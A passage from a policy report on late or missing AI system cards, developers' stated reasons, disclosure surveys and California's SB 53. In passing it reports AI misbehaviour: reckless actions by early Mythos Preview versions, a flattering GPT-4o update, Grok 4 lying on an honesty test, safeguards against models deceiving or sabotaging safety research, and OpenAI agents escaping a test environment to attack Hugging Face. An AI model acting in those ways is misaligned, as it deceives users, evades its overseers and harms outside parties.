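Companies constantly try out versions of their models on small groups of users, and requiring a report on each would end most of these trials. Emergency fixes should not have to wait for a report either. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night because speed mattered. Separate reports would also burden readers, since a business that uses one model for a year might have to search a dozen addenda, each referring to the last. OpenAI lists corrections to its GPT-6 Astra card by date on the same page as the card. A similar page for each model name, with the current scores at the top and the wording of the default instructions below, would spare readers most of that search.

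## Reasons of time, secrecy and security

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Each excuse fits only some models, but other reasons for a late or minimal card could apply to any launch. Staff need time to write a card, the developer may learn something worth including from early use, details could help attackers or rivals, and governments may already have seen the results. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to offer to the public, is a useful test of most of these reasons.

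### A full card for a withheld model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a small group of partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted defenders to use it first. Anthropic still published a system card that day, which was 244 pages long according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

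The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic published for a model it did not make generally available. Anthropic wrote that it considered documenting the model important while it developed the next models for general use. The card included an appendix on self-harm, eating disorders and political bias, although Anthropic thought these tests less relevant to a model with so few users.

A company can therefore publish a detailed report before general release, and restricted access alone does not explain why Google has no card for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Anthropic had no public launch to hold up, so a few extra days of writing would have done it little harm. The same delay would do more harm to a company racing a rival to market.

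### Staff time

Releases now come weeks apart. xAI launched Grok 4.6 only 35 days after Grok 4.5. If a careful system card takes a month to write, and the people writing it must also test the next model, each card delays the next round of tests. A rushed card is also more likely to contain mistakes, as xAI's repeated corrections suggest.

Developers rarely, if ever, publicly blame a late card on lack of time. The OpenAI employee Roon came close when he defended the o1 card by saying that fast progress meant more cards to write. Anthropic described a related problem with Mythos Preview. Trials with human experts take longer than automated tests, so the company ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model. It then compared that snapshot's automated scores with those of the later one and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. This saved time, and readers at least knew which results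 came from the older version.

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after it first gave staff an early version on 24 February. xAI also took 42 days to publish its seven-page card for Grok 4, counting from the public launch. If xAI had already run its tests by the launch, as its adviser Dan Hendrycks said, the time needed to write seven pages is unlikely to explain the delay.

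Publishing quickly may have made Anthropic's system card less accurate. The day after publication, the company removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. But readers had the rest of the card in the meantime, which seems better than waiting weeks for a more accurate one.

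Lack of time is also a weak reason for publishing nothing, since OpenAI covered its GPT-Live voice models in five pages. Developers set their own launch dates, so a company with no time to write a card has usually chosen to launch before finishing one.

### Learning from early use

Google's Tulsee Doshi used a version of this argument to defend the experimental label. OpenAI made the underlying point more fully in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," it wrote. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an earlier example of behavior that OpenAI's tests missed.

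This is a strong reason to release models in stages and update reports afterwards. It is a much weaker reason to launch without a report, and OpenAI did not use it to justify that. OpenAI learned from failures that appeared in internal use, so a company can find such problems before public release and include them in the first card.

Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, and the model's card described reckless actions by early internal versions. Anthropic also admitted to finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. People who use a model in its first weeks most need such information, because they will run into faults that nobody has fixed yet.

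### Details that could help attackers

Google made the general security argument in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which advised the Trump administration on AI policy. It urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting round a model's protections.

The argument is strongest for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of apparently serious flaws in other people's software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have given criminals a list of targets.

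For some of the flaws, Anthropic published a hash of the document containing the withheld details. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the document, but anyone who later gets the document can compute the hash again and confirm that it is the same document. Anthropic promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the flaws were apparently still open, so the original worry was real.

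The security blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, complains that the hacking section of the 244-page card omits the number of newly found flaws, a breakdown by severity and the false-alarm rate. The complaint is fair, because publishing the number of flaws would not help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues supplied some of the missing information in a separate post. Expert reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

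Publishing a score can also reveal a danger without adding much to it. The team tested whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had since patched, into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These results show attackers that Mythos Preview is worth stealing, which is a risk, but not how to attack a browser. Security can therefore justify leaving methods out of a system card, but seldom results.

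### Details that could help competitors

In the same advice to the government, given on 13 March 2025, Google warned against rules that would expose trade secrets or let competitors copy products. It also recommended that policymakers encourage model cards, which it called "already an industry norm". Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card 12 days later.

xAI has pressed the argument about competitors furthest, by taking it to court. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information. xAI sued in December 2025. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes its argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its request to suspend the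 law, xAI said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it builds its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction. xAI may still win the case with more specific evidence.

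The ruling is only partly relevant to system cards, because AB 2013 concerns training data, while most disputes over cards concern how the finished model behaves. The case for secrecy is stronger for data. A rival that learned which datasets xAI had bought might buy them too, but learning how often Grok 4 lied on the MASK test would not help it build a better model. If xAI struggled to explain what it would lose by summarising its data, a company would probably find it even harder to explain how publishing a refusal rate would hurt it.

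Other developers' behaviour also weakens xAI's claim. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries under the law without apparent difficulty, though OpenAI's was especially general.

Some details of safety testing may still be valuable to rivals. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a highly efficient new test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea. But he points out that the legal definition of a trade secret is very broad and that often nobody checks a company's claim until it reaches court. Until then, the company has an incentive to treat doubtful secrets as real ones.

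### Results that governments have already seen

Governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not, and a developer can show them results that would be dangerous to publish. In its March 2025 advice, Google proposed that a developer's home government test the most capable models and that other countries accept the results. Nolan reported that Google also cited the UK AI Security Institute's testing when British lawmakers criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro release. But Google did not claim that such testing could replace a card, and the institute received the model only after launch.

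Anthropic gave government bodies and other outside groups access to Mythos Preview to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It used their results in its own risk assessment and still published a system card.

Most of the people a card is for, such as hospital staff choosing a chatbot, also cannot use private test results that only a government has read. Google itself wrote that model cards help ensure that "deployers and end users receive relevant information".

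### Competitive pressure and a friendlier government

Critics blame competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be faster, first and dominant was "more prevalent than it used to be", and Kevin Bankston described a "competitive rush to dominate the field". The reporters also cited politics, noting that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that policies for growth should come before safety.

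Reports about testing support the idea of a rush. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness (The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*).

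These reports are about testing, and their implications for system cards are unclear. A company that does less testing by people has less to publish, but if its automated tests finish in days, it also has results to publish sooner.

The change of government cannot explain the longest delay, for the GPT-4o card, because Biden was still president at the time. OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 card on the day the model launched, a few weeks after Trump took office.

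Competition fits more of the cases, but it does not always produce a late card. xAI launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google launched Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Both models had cards by launch day, although each company had published a card weeks late earlier that year. Competition gives companies more reason to launch before a card is ready, but they still decide whether to wait.

### What would separate the explanations

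Published cards provide some evidence of whether companies delayed them to learn from early use, because a card delayed for that reason should report what users found. xAI's card for Grok 4 omitted the best-known fault that users had found, its searches for Elon Musk's opinions.

Information left out of a system card for secrecy should usually stay out, because a trade secret or a dangerous method rarely becomes safe to publish within a few weeks. A developer that later publishes information it had withheld needs to explain what changed. If the information was about a software flaw, the developer could say that the maintainers had since patched it. Google has given no such explanation for its delay in naming Gemini 2.5 Pro's outside testers.

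Staff time and competitive pressure are harder to tell apart, because a company in a race may decide not to wait the days it takes to write a card. Its internal records would show when the tests ended, when someone finished a draft of the card, how long approval took and whether anyone proposed postponing the launch. If a finished draft waited three weeks for approval, writing time was not the obstacle. If managers brought the launch forward after a rival's announcement while staff were still testing, the obstacle was probably competitive pressure.

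Outsiders seldom see such records, but there are other ways to check a company's reasons. Hattingh proposes that developers who claim trade secrecy in legally required safety documents submit their redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them.

Developers could adapt Anthropic's use of hashes to let outsiders check late cards. A company could publish a hash of its finished test results on launch day and the results later. Anyone could then confirm that the results existed at launch and that the company had not altered them since. This would take almost no staff time and reveal nothing to attackers or rivals, so a company that really was short of time or worried about secrecy would have little reason to refuse. Until the results came out, though, users would know no more about the model's faults than they do now.

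## How often cards are missing or late

Eight of the launches described so far had a late card or no card, and all eight came from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

| Model | First public access | First card | Lag in days | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Voice features brought new risks |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | More testing before a wider release |
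| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Before 25 March 2025 | None | – | Experimental release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Experimental release |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 (trade press) | 7 April 2026 | 28 | None reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | None reported |

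The table omits updates to models already in use, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. The six late cards took between 6 and 87 days to appear, with a median of 25.5 days.

These publicised cases cannot show how often cards are missing or late. Most became known because a journalist, a watchdog or a rival's employee complained, and cards published on time draw no such complaints. Missing cards for obscure models also attract little attention, so the cases could make the problem look more or less common than it is. Calculating a rate would require a full list of releases, a rule for what counts as a release, and the date each card first appeared.

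The public record is almost good enough to estimate how often xAI's cards are missing or late. Of five launches with usable dates, from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, three had a late card. But five launches is a small sample, and it leaves out models such as Grok 4.3, for which it is unclear whether xAI published a card at all.

Collections of existing cards don't help measure how often cards are missing, because they can't include the missing ones. Free Systems compared 28 cards for models released between April 2025 and September 2026, and none of them are from the table above. The only xAI card among them, for Grok 4.6, came out on launch day.

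### A count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed all 857 models that nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Of these, 741 were for products and 116 for research, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

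For each release, the researchers recorded when it first became public, its licence and whether outsiders could download its weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A result counted only if it was a number or substantive finding about that model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count.

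| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Results public at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results found, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not explained | 13 | 1.5% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases (3.6%) that had a safety result for a named model. The press accounts do not explain the last 13 releases. Their documents may have discussed safety without giving a result that met the definition, or given one only for a sister model, but this is a guess. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date the results for six of the 31, a common problem with older cards. Neither gap affects the overall finding much. If the results for all six had come out by launch day, the share of releases with timely results would be 1.8%.

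The companies that did publish results usually published them late. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports a median delay of 42 days for the 16 late releases, the same as for Grok 4, and a maximum of 349 days. The longest lag in the table of American launches is less than a third of that maximum.

SemiAnalysis warned that finding no result does not prove a company ran no test. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document on its models that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests.

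Most of these releases were unlike the launches of GPT-4o and Grok 4. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and did not count the main model's results for smaller models in the same family. Suppose one company releases ten model families in eight sizes each and publishes results for the largest model in every family. It has results for 10 of 80 releases, or 12.5%. A second company releases ten single models and publishes results for five, or 50%. The second company has the higher percentage, although it reported on only half of its main models and the first reported on all of them. SemiAnalysis therefore advised against using the percentages to rank the companies.

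One reason to count this way is that smaller or specially trained versions can behave differently from the model the company tested. But the method lowers the overall share by an unknown amount. Even if all 31 results were for main models, most main models would have results only if the list of 857 included fewer than 62 of them. That would be about seven per company in nearly six years, which seems low, so most main models probably had no published results.

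The review also goes back to 2021, when few people expected a safety report with every language model. OpenAI published its GPT-4 card two years later. The figure for reasoning models is a better indication of current practice because nearly all of them are recent. Antipov reports that SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of them.

The launch-day documents were also narrow. Only four of the nine covered the model's behaviour, such as harmful answers. Three included tests of hacking or biological abilities, and the document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such dangers. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

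SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its review cannot show how much more often they publish. The difference is probably large for flagship models. Free Systems' collection has nine OpenAI cards from about a year and a half, as many as the launch-day results SemiAnalysis found for all nine Chinese companies since 2021. But a fair comparison would have to include every small Gemma model from Google and every minor version in OpenAI's API, which would make the American share much lower than a list of flagships suggests.

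A fair comparison would also have to use SemiAnalysis's definition, which doesn't require a system card and which a single published refusal rate would have met. Under that definition, OpenAI's four risk ratings for GPT-4o would probably have counted as a launch-day result, although the card came 87 days later. GPT-4.1 would have moved from missing to 30 days late, because OpenAI published scores for it on its Safety Evaluations Hub. A demand for long documents therefore doesn't explain the Chinese companies' low numbers.

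### Scores for what cards contain

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) scores the content of developers' documents for 50 models on a 100-point scale. Safety evaluations are worth 25 points, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20, and training data and basic model details 15 each. The remaining 25 points cover intended use, inputs and outputs, hardware and energy, and safeguards.

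These weights favour safety, but a developer that published nothing about safety tests, critical risks or safeguards could still score 51, which is fairly good in a study where most companies scored below 60. A description of the model's architecture is worth four points, while the results of adversarial testing are worth one, even though their absence from Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew much criticism.

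To score each item, a program searched the web for relevant documents and passed the findings to three language models. Each model labelled the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label was used. This removes a mistake by one model but not a mistake that all three make, and if the search misses a document, the company can lose points for something it published. The paper describes 23 items, but its table of weights lists 36.

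The largest gap was in results on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 points. The item is worth four points, so if all 50 count, they lost about three-quarters of a possible 200. They lost 124 points on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. This order depends partly on the weights, because the group can lose at most 50 points on an item worth one point.

xAI came out among the best companies, with about 80%, in a year when its most important card was 42 days late. These facts are compatible because the scoring ignores lateness. Companies earn half a point for giving the model's release date and nothing for publishing the card by then. The program scores whatever it can find on the day it runs. On 1 August 2025 it would have found no card for Grok 4, and from 20 August it would have found one and given full credit for every detailed item.

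A high score also does not mean that the results were good or the tests suitable. xAI's disclosure that Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in an honesty test is the sort of detail that earns points for reporting on deception. That is reasonable for a measure of openness, but it means the 80% score does not measure safety.

That same month, human graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reached a different conclusion about xAI, placing it in a lower tier with major gaps in what it disclosed about risk assessment. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, before Grok 4.1 came out, while the Atlas included that model's card. The difference in dates explains at most part of the disagreement, because the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were already public. More importantly, the institute judged how well companies assess risks, while the Atlas checked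 whether their documents covered each topic in detail.

The program cost less than six cents per model, so someone could run it on the day of every launch and again each week to record when each piece of information appeared. These records would also help because companies overwrite the original dates on their cards.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures openness more broadly. Companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to disclose test results on abilities and risks, but too little about their methods for others to reproduce the tests. They also said little about outside testers, or about overlap between training data and test questions, which can inflate test scores.

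For each indicator, graders give a company one point or none and publish their reasons. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses o3 and o4-mini, shows how strict this can be. On the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing resources, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it trained the models on public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, but CRFM gave no point for this because the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI also gave no figure for the size of the training data, where a rough one such as three trillion tokens would have been enough.

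OpenAI published the card for o3 and o4-mini on launch day, with test results for dangerous capabilities, but still missed 28 of the first 29 points in this index. A low score can come from secrecy about data, energy or water, so it is a poor measure of whether a company reports its safety tests on time.

The fall from 58 to 40 is also hard to interpret. An average can drop because companies publish less, because graders add stricter questions, or because they add companies that are less open. The graders' sources may have changed too. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes the 2024 edition as relying on data that developers supplied, whereas the 2025 entry for OpenAI quotes the company's public documents. If developers had volunteered more than they published, scores would fall once graders used only public material.

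Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The index attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid the bottom but having little reason to aim for the top. This is plausible and consistent with Google publishing a short card after weeks of criticism, but the scores alone cannot confirm a motive.

### Scorecards of the pledges

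*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on whether they kept the commitments of July 2023. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the text. A company gets a point when public documents show that it did what the indicator describes.

Using the pledge's exact words keeps the scorers from inventing stricter promises than the companies made, but it also gives the scorecard the same gaps as the pledge. The pledge gives no date for publishing a card, so a card that came out three months after launch can earn the same point as one that came out on launch day. Some indicators are very easy to meet, such as whether the company advances AI safety research. Since each company gets one set of scores, a missing card for one model may make no difference if the company published cards for its other models.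 The scorecard can also understate compliance, because a company that kept a promise privately would get no point.

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess on one point, the safety frameworks due in February 2025. That month the Midas Project, the watchdog that later noticed xAI's missed deadline, published a tracker of the sixteen original signatories. Most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release as reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy. This standard is demanding, since a company that published a framework missing one required element would fail it.

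METR checked only whether a framework existed and counted twelve companies that had published one. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These companies make up all 20 signatories, so 60% had kept the promise on this easier test.

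Neither count covers system cards, and a company's record on frameworks does not predict its record on cards. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had no framework on METR's list, yet its GLM-5.3 came closest among the Chinese models to having a published assessment of dangerous capabilities. xAI had a finished framework by August 2025 but released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 before their cards were ready. A published framework can also be incomplete. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

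## Laws that require a report at release

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required a developer to publish a safety report no later than the day it releases a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Unlike the voluntary pledges, the law has a numerical test for which models it covers, a deadline for the report and a fine for violations.

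### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Running continuously at 10^15 operations a second each, 100,000 chips would take about eleven and a half days to reach that number. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. The definition applies regardless of how the model compares with its rivals.

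A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large", and has additional legal duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| What the report must contain | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under its safety framework |
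| Maximum fine | The penalty clause names only large developers | $1 million per violation |

The statute calls this document a transparency report, and a system card that contains the listed information meets the requirement. The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

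This deadline can come well before public access. The imaginary company gave its model to thirty chosen firms on 2 March, opened a public preview on 25 March and published its card on 6 May. Those firms are third parties, so unless they were mainly testing the model, the report was due on 2 March and came 65 days late. Use by the company's own staff does not trigger a public report, but large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

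The required contents are much narrower than those of a full system card. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A large developer does not have to report how often its chatbot gives harmful medical advice or how often jailbreaks succeed. Even for catastrophic risks, it must publish only "summaries", with no minimum length and no duty to include scores. A paragraph naming the tests and stating that the model stayed below every threshold might be enough, provided it was true. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic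 risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This exception does not allow them to publish a report late.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. Watchdogs and injured users can complain, but they cannot sue under the penalty clause. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

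### When an update counts

A developer also owes a report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The statute does not define the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework.

How well this works depends on the company's wording. If a rule requires a report for any update that raises a score on a named hacking test by five points, outsiders could check whether the company followed it, as long as the company published the scores. They could not check this for a rule that covers every update the company "judges significant".

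A company can also change its definition of a substantial modification. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so on a literal reading it could loosen the definition and release an update under it before publishing the change or explaining it. Frontier developers below the revenue limit must also report substantial modifications, but they don't need a framework, so no definition applies to them.

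### The 2025 launches under the 2026 rules

The law was not in force when Google, OpenAI and xAI released the models that drew the most criticism in 2025, so none of those releases broke it. Applying the law's text to those releases shows which of the companies' reasons would be valid under it.

The first difficulty is that it is unclear whether these models exceeded the 10^26 training compute threshold, because none of the companies disclosed a total at launch. xAI claimed a more than tenfold increase for Grok 4, but the total can't be calculated without the starting figure. The dates below therefore apply only if the model was above the threshold.

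| Launch | Report due | Required information published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, or 4 April if the experimental stage counted as development | 28 April 2025, at the earliest | 34 or 24 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Never, in a report on that model | – |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025, but only if OpenAI's framework treated the update as substantial | Never | – |
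| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

The exception covers only access whose *primary* purpose is development or evaluation, so Google's "experimental" label probably would not have exempted Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was offering the model to subscribers as part of a product they paid for, and within days to everyone else who used the app. That looks like a release for use, with feedback as a benefit to Google. Google could have argued that the access was for development, since Tulsee Doshi had said that it releases experimental models to collect feedback and improve them. That argument would have been very hard to make from 4 April, when Google began charging software developers for the model.

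The 16 April card would not have ended the delay, because it had no results from tests under Google's safety framework. On 28 April, Google added a finding on hacking and said that outside testers had taken part, but it did not name them. British lawmakers asked Google to name its testers, but SB 53 would not have required that, since a report has to cover only "the extent" of outside testers' involvement.

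OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Under the statute, that would have depended entirely on compute, not on how OpenAI ranked its models or whether o3 was stronger. If GPT-4.1 was above the compute limit, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on the day the model entered the API. The report could have been short, because most of the basic items, such as the release date and intended uses, belong in any launch post, and OpenAI could have summarised the catastrophic risks by explaining why GPT-4.1 was less dangerous than o3. The scores OpenAI posted on its Safety Evaluations Hub a month later would not have been a substitute, because they covered everyday harms and factual errors.

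OpenAI would not have had to publish a report for a model below the limit. A cheaper model is not necessarily below it, because the limit applies to training compute, while the price customers pay depends mostly on the cost of running the model. The statute also does not specify whether a larger model's compute counts towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it, meaning one that learns from its output. If it does not count, a company could sell a distilled model with much of the larger one's ability without publishing a report on it.

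The law would probably have made no difference to the flattering GPT-4o update, because flattery is not among the gains in ability that trigger new tests under OpenAI's framework. Even if OpenAI had treated the update as substantial, the report would have dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI could have published a lawful report on 24 April 2025 without mentioning the flattery that led it to withdraw the update days later.

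Grok 4 is the clearest case, since xAI could not have given Google's reason or OpenAI's. xAI's own revenue might have been too small for the stricter duties, but the revenue of affiliates also counts. Affiliates include companies under common control, and Elon Musk's social network X took in far more than $500 million a year. xAI would have been 42 days late with the report. It would also have been in breach because its only safety framework was a draft that excluded models already in development. The Attorney General could have sought a fine for each breach.

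### Launches since January 2026

California's SB 53 was in force when xAI, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. The model's card is dated 14 July. SpaceX's revenue is in the billions, and xAI had already written that its safety framework complied with the law. The statute has no exception for models that are unavailable in some countries, so Grok 4.5's later release in the European Union did not change the deadline.

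The six-day gap would be a violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, if training took more than 10^26 operations and xAI had not already published the required summaries elsewhere on its website. Training probably passed that threshold, since xAI compared the model with its rivals' best, but a fine would require more certainty than that. The summaries do not have to be in a document called a card, but the launch reportedly came without any safety benchmarks, which suggests that xAI had not published them. The same two conditions apply to Grok 4.20, whose card apparently came 28 days late.

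The wide meaning of "deploy" also matters for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google can say its card is not late while the public has no access, but trusted cyber defenders who use the model in their own work are third parties. If Carbon passed the compute limit, Google had to publish a transparency report when the first of them began using it. Testing the model for Google would be exempt. Carbon had no entry in Google's list of model cards 26 days after the announcement, but Google may have published the required summaries elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided such questions by publishing full cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview on the day that restricted access to each model began.

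### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 together with its system card. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing its framework deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

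OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and said it was "confident in our compliance". It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card.

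Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed this reply. He wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project also objected, arguing that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI's own statement that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy weakens its position. If the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, the company's judgement decides whether they apply.

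Ambiguous frameworks make SB 53 harder to enforce. Companies write the frameworks themselves, and a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one. A large developer that expects to be sued over its framework therefore has a reason to make it less specific. The law's ban on misleading statements helps little, because a company can plead good faith if it sincerely holds a reasonable interpretation of its own rules.

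Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

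California sued OpenAI nine months later, over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a complaint in San Francisco seeking an injunction, civil penalties and other relief. He accused the company of testing dangerous models without enough safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions.

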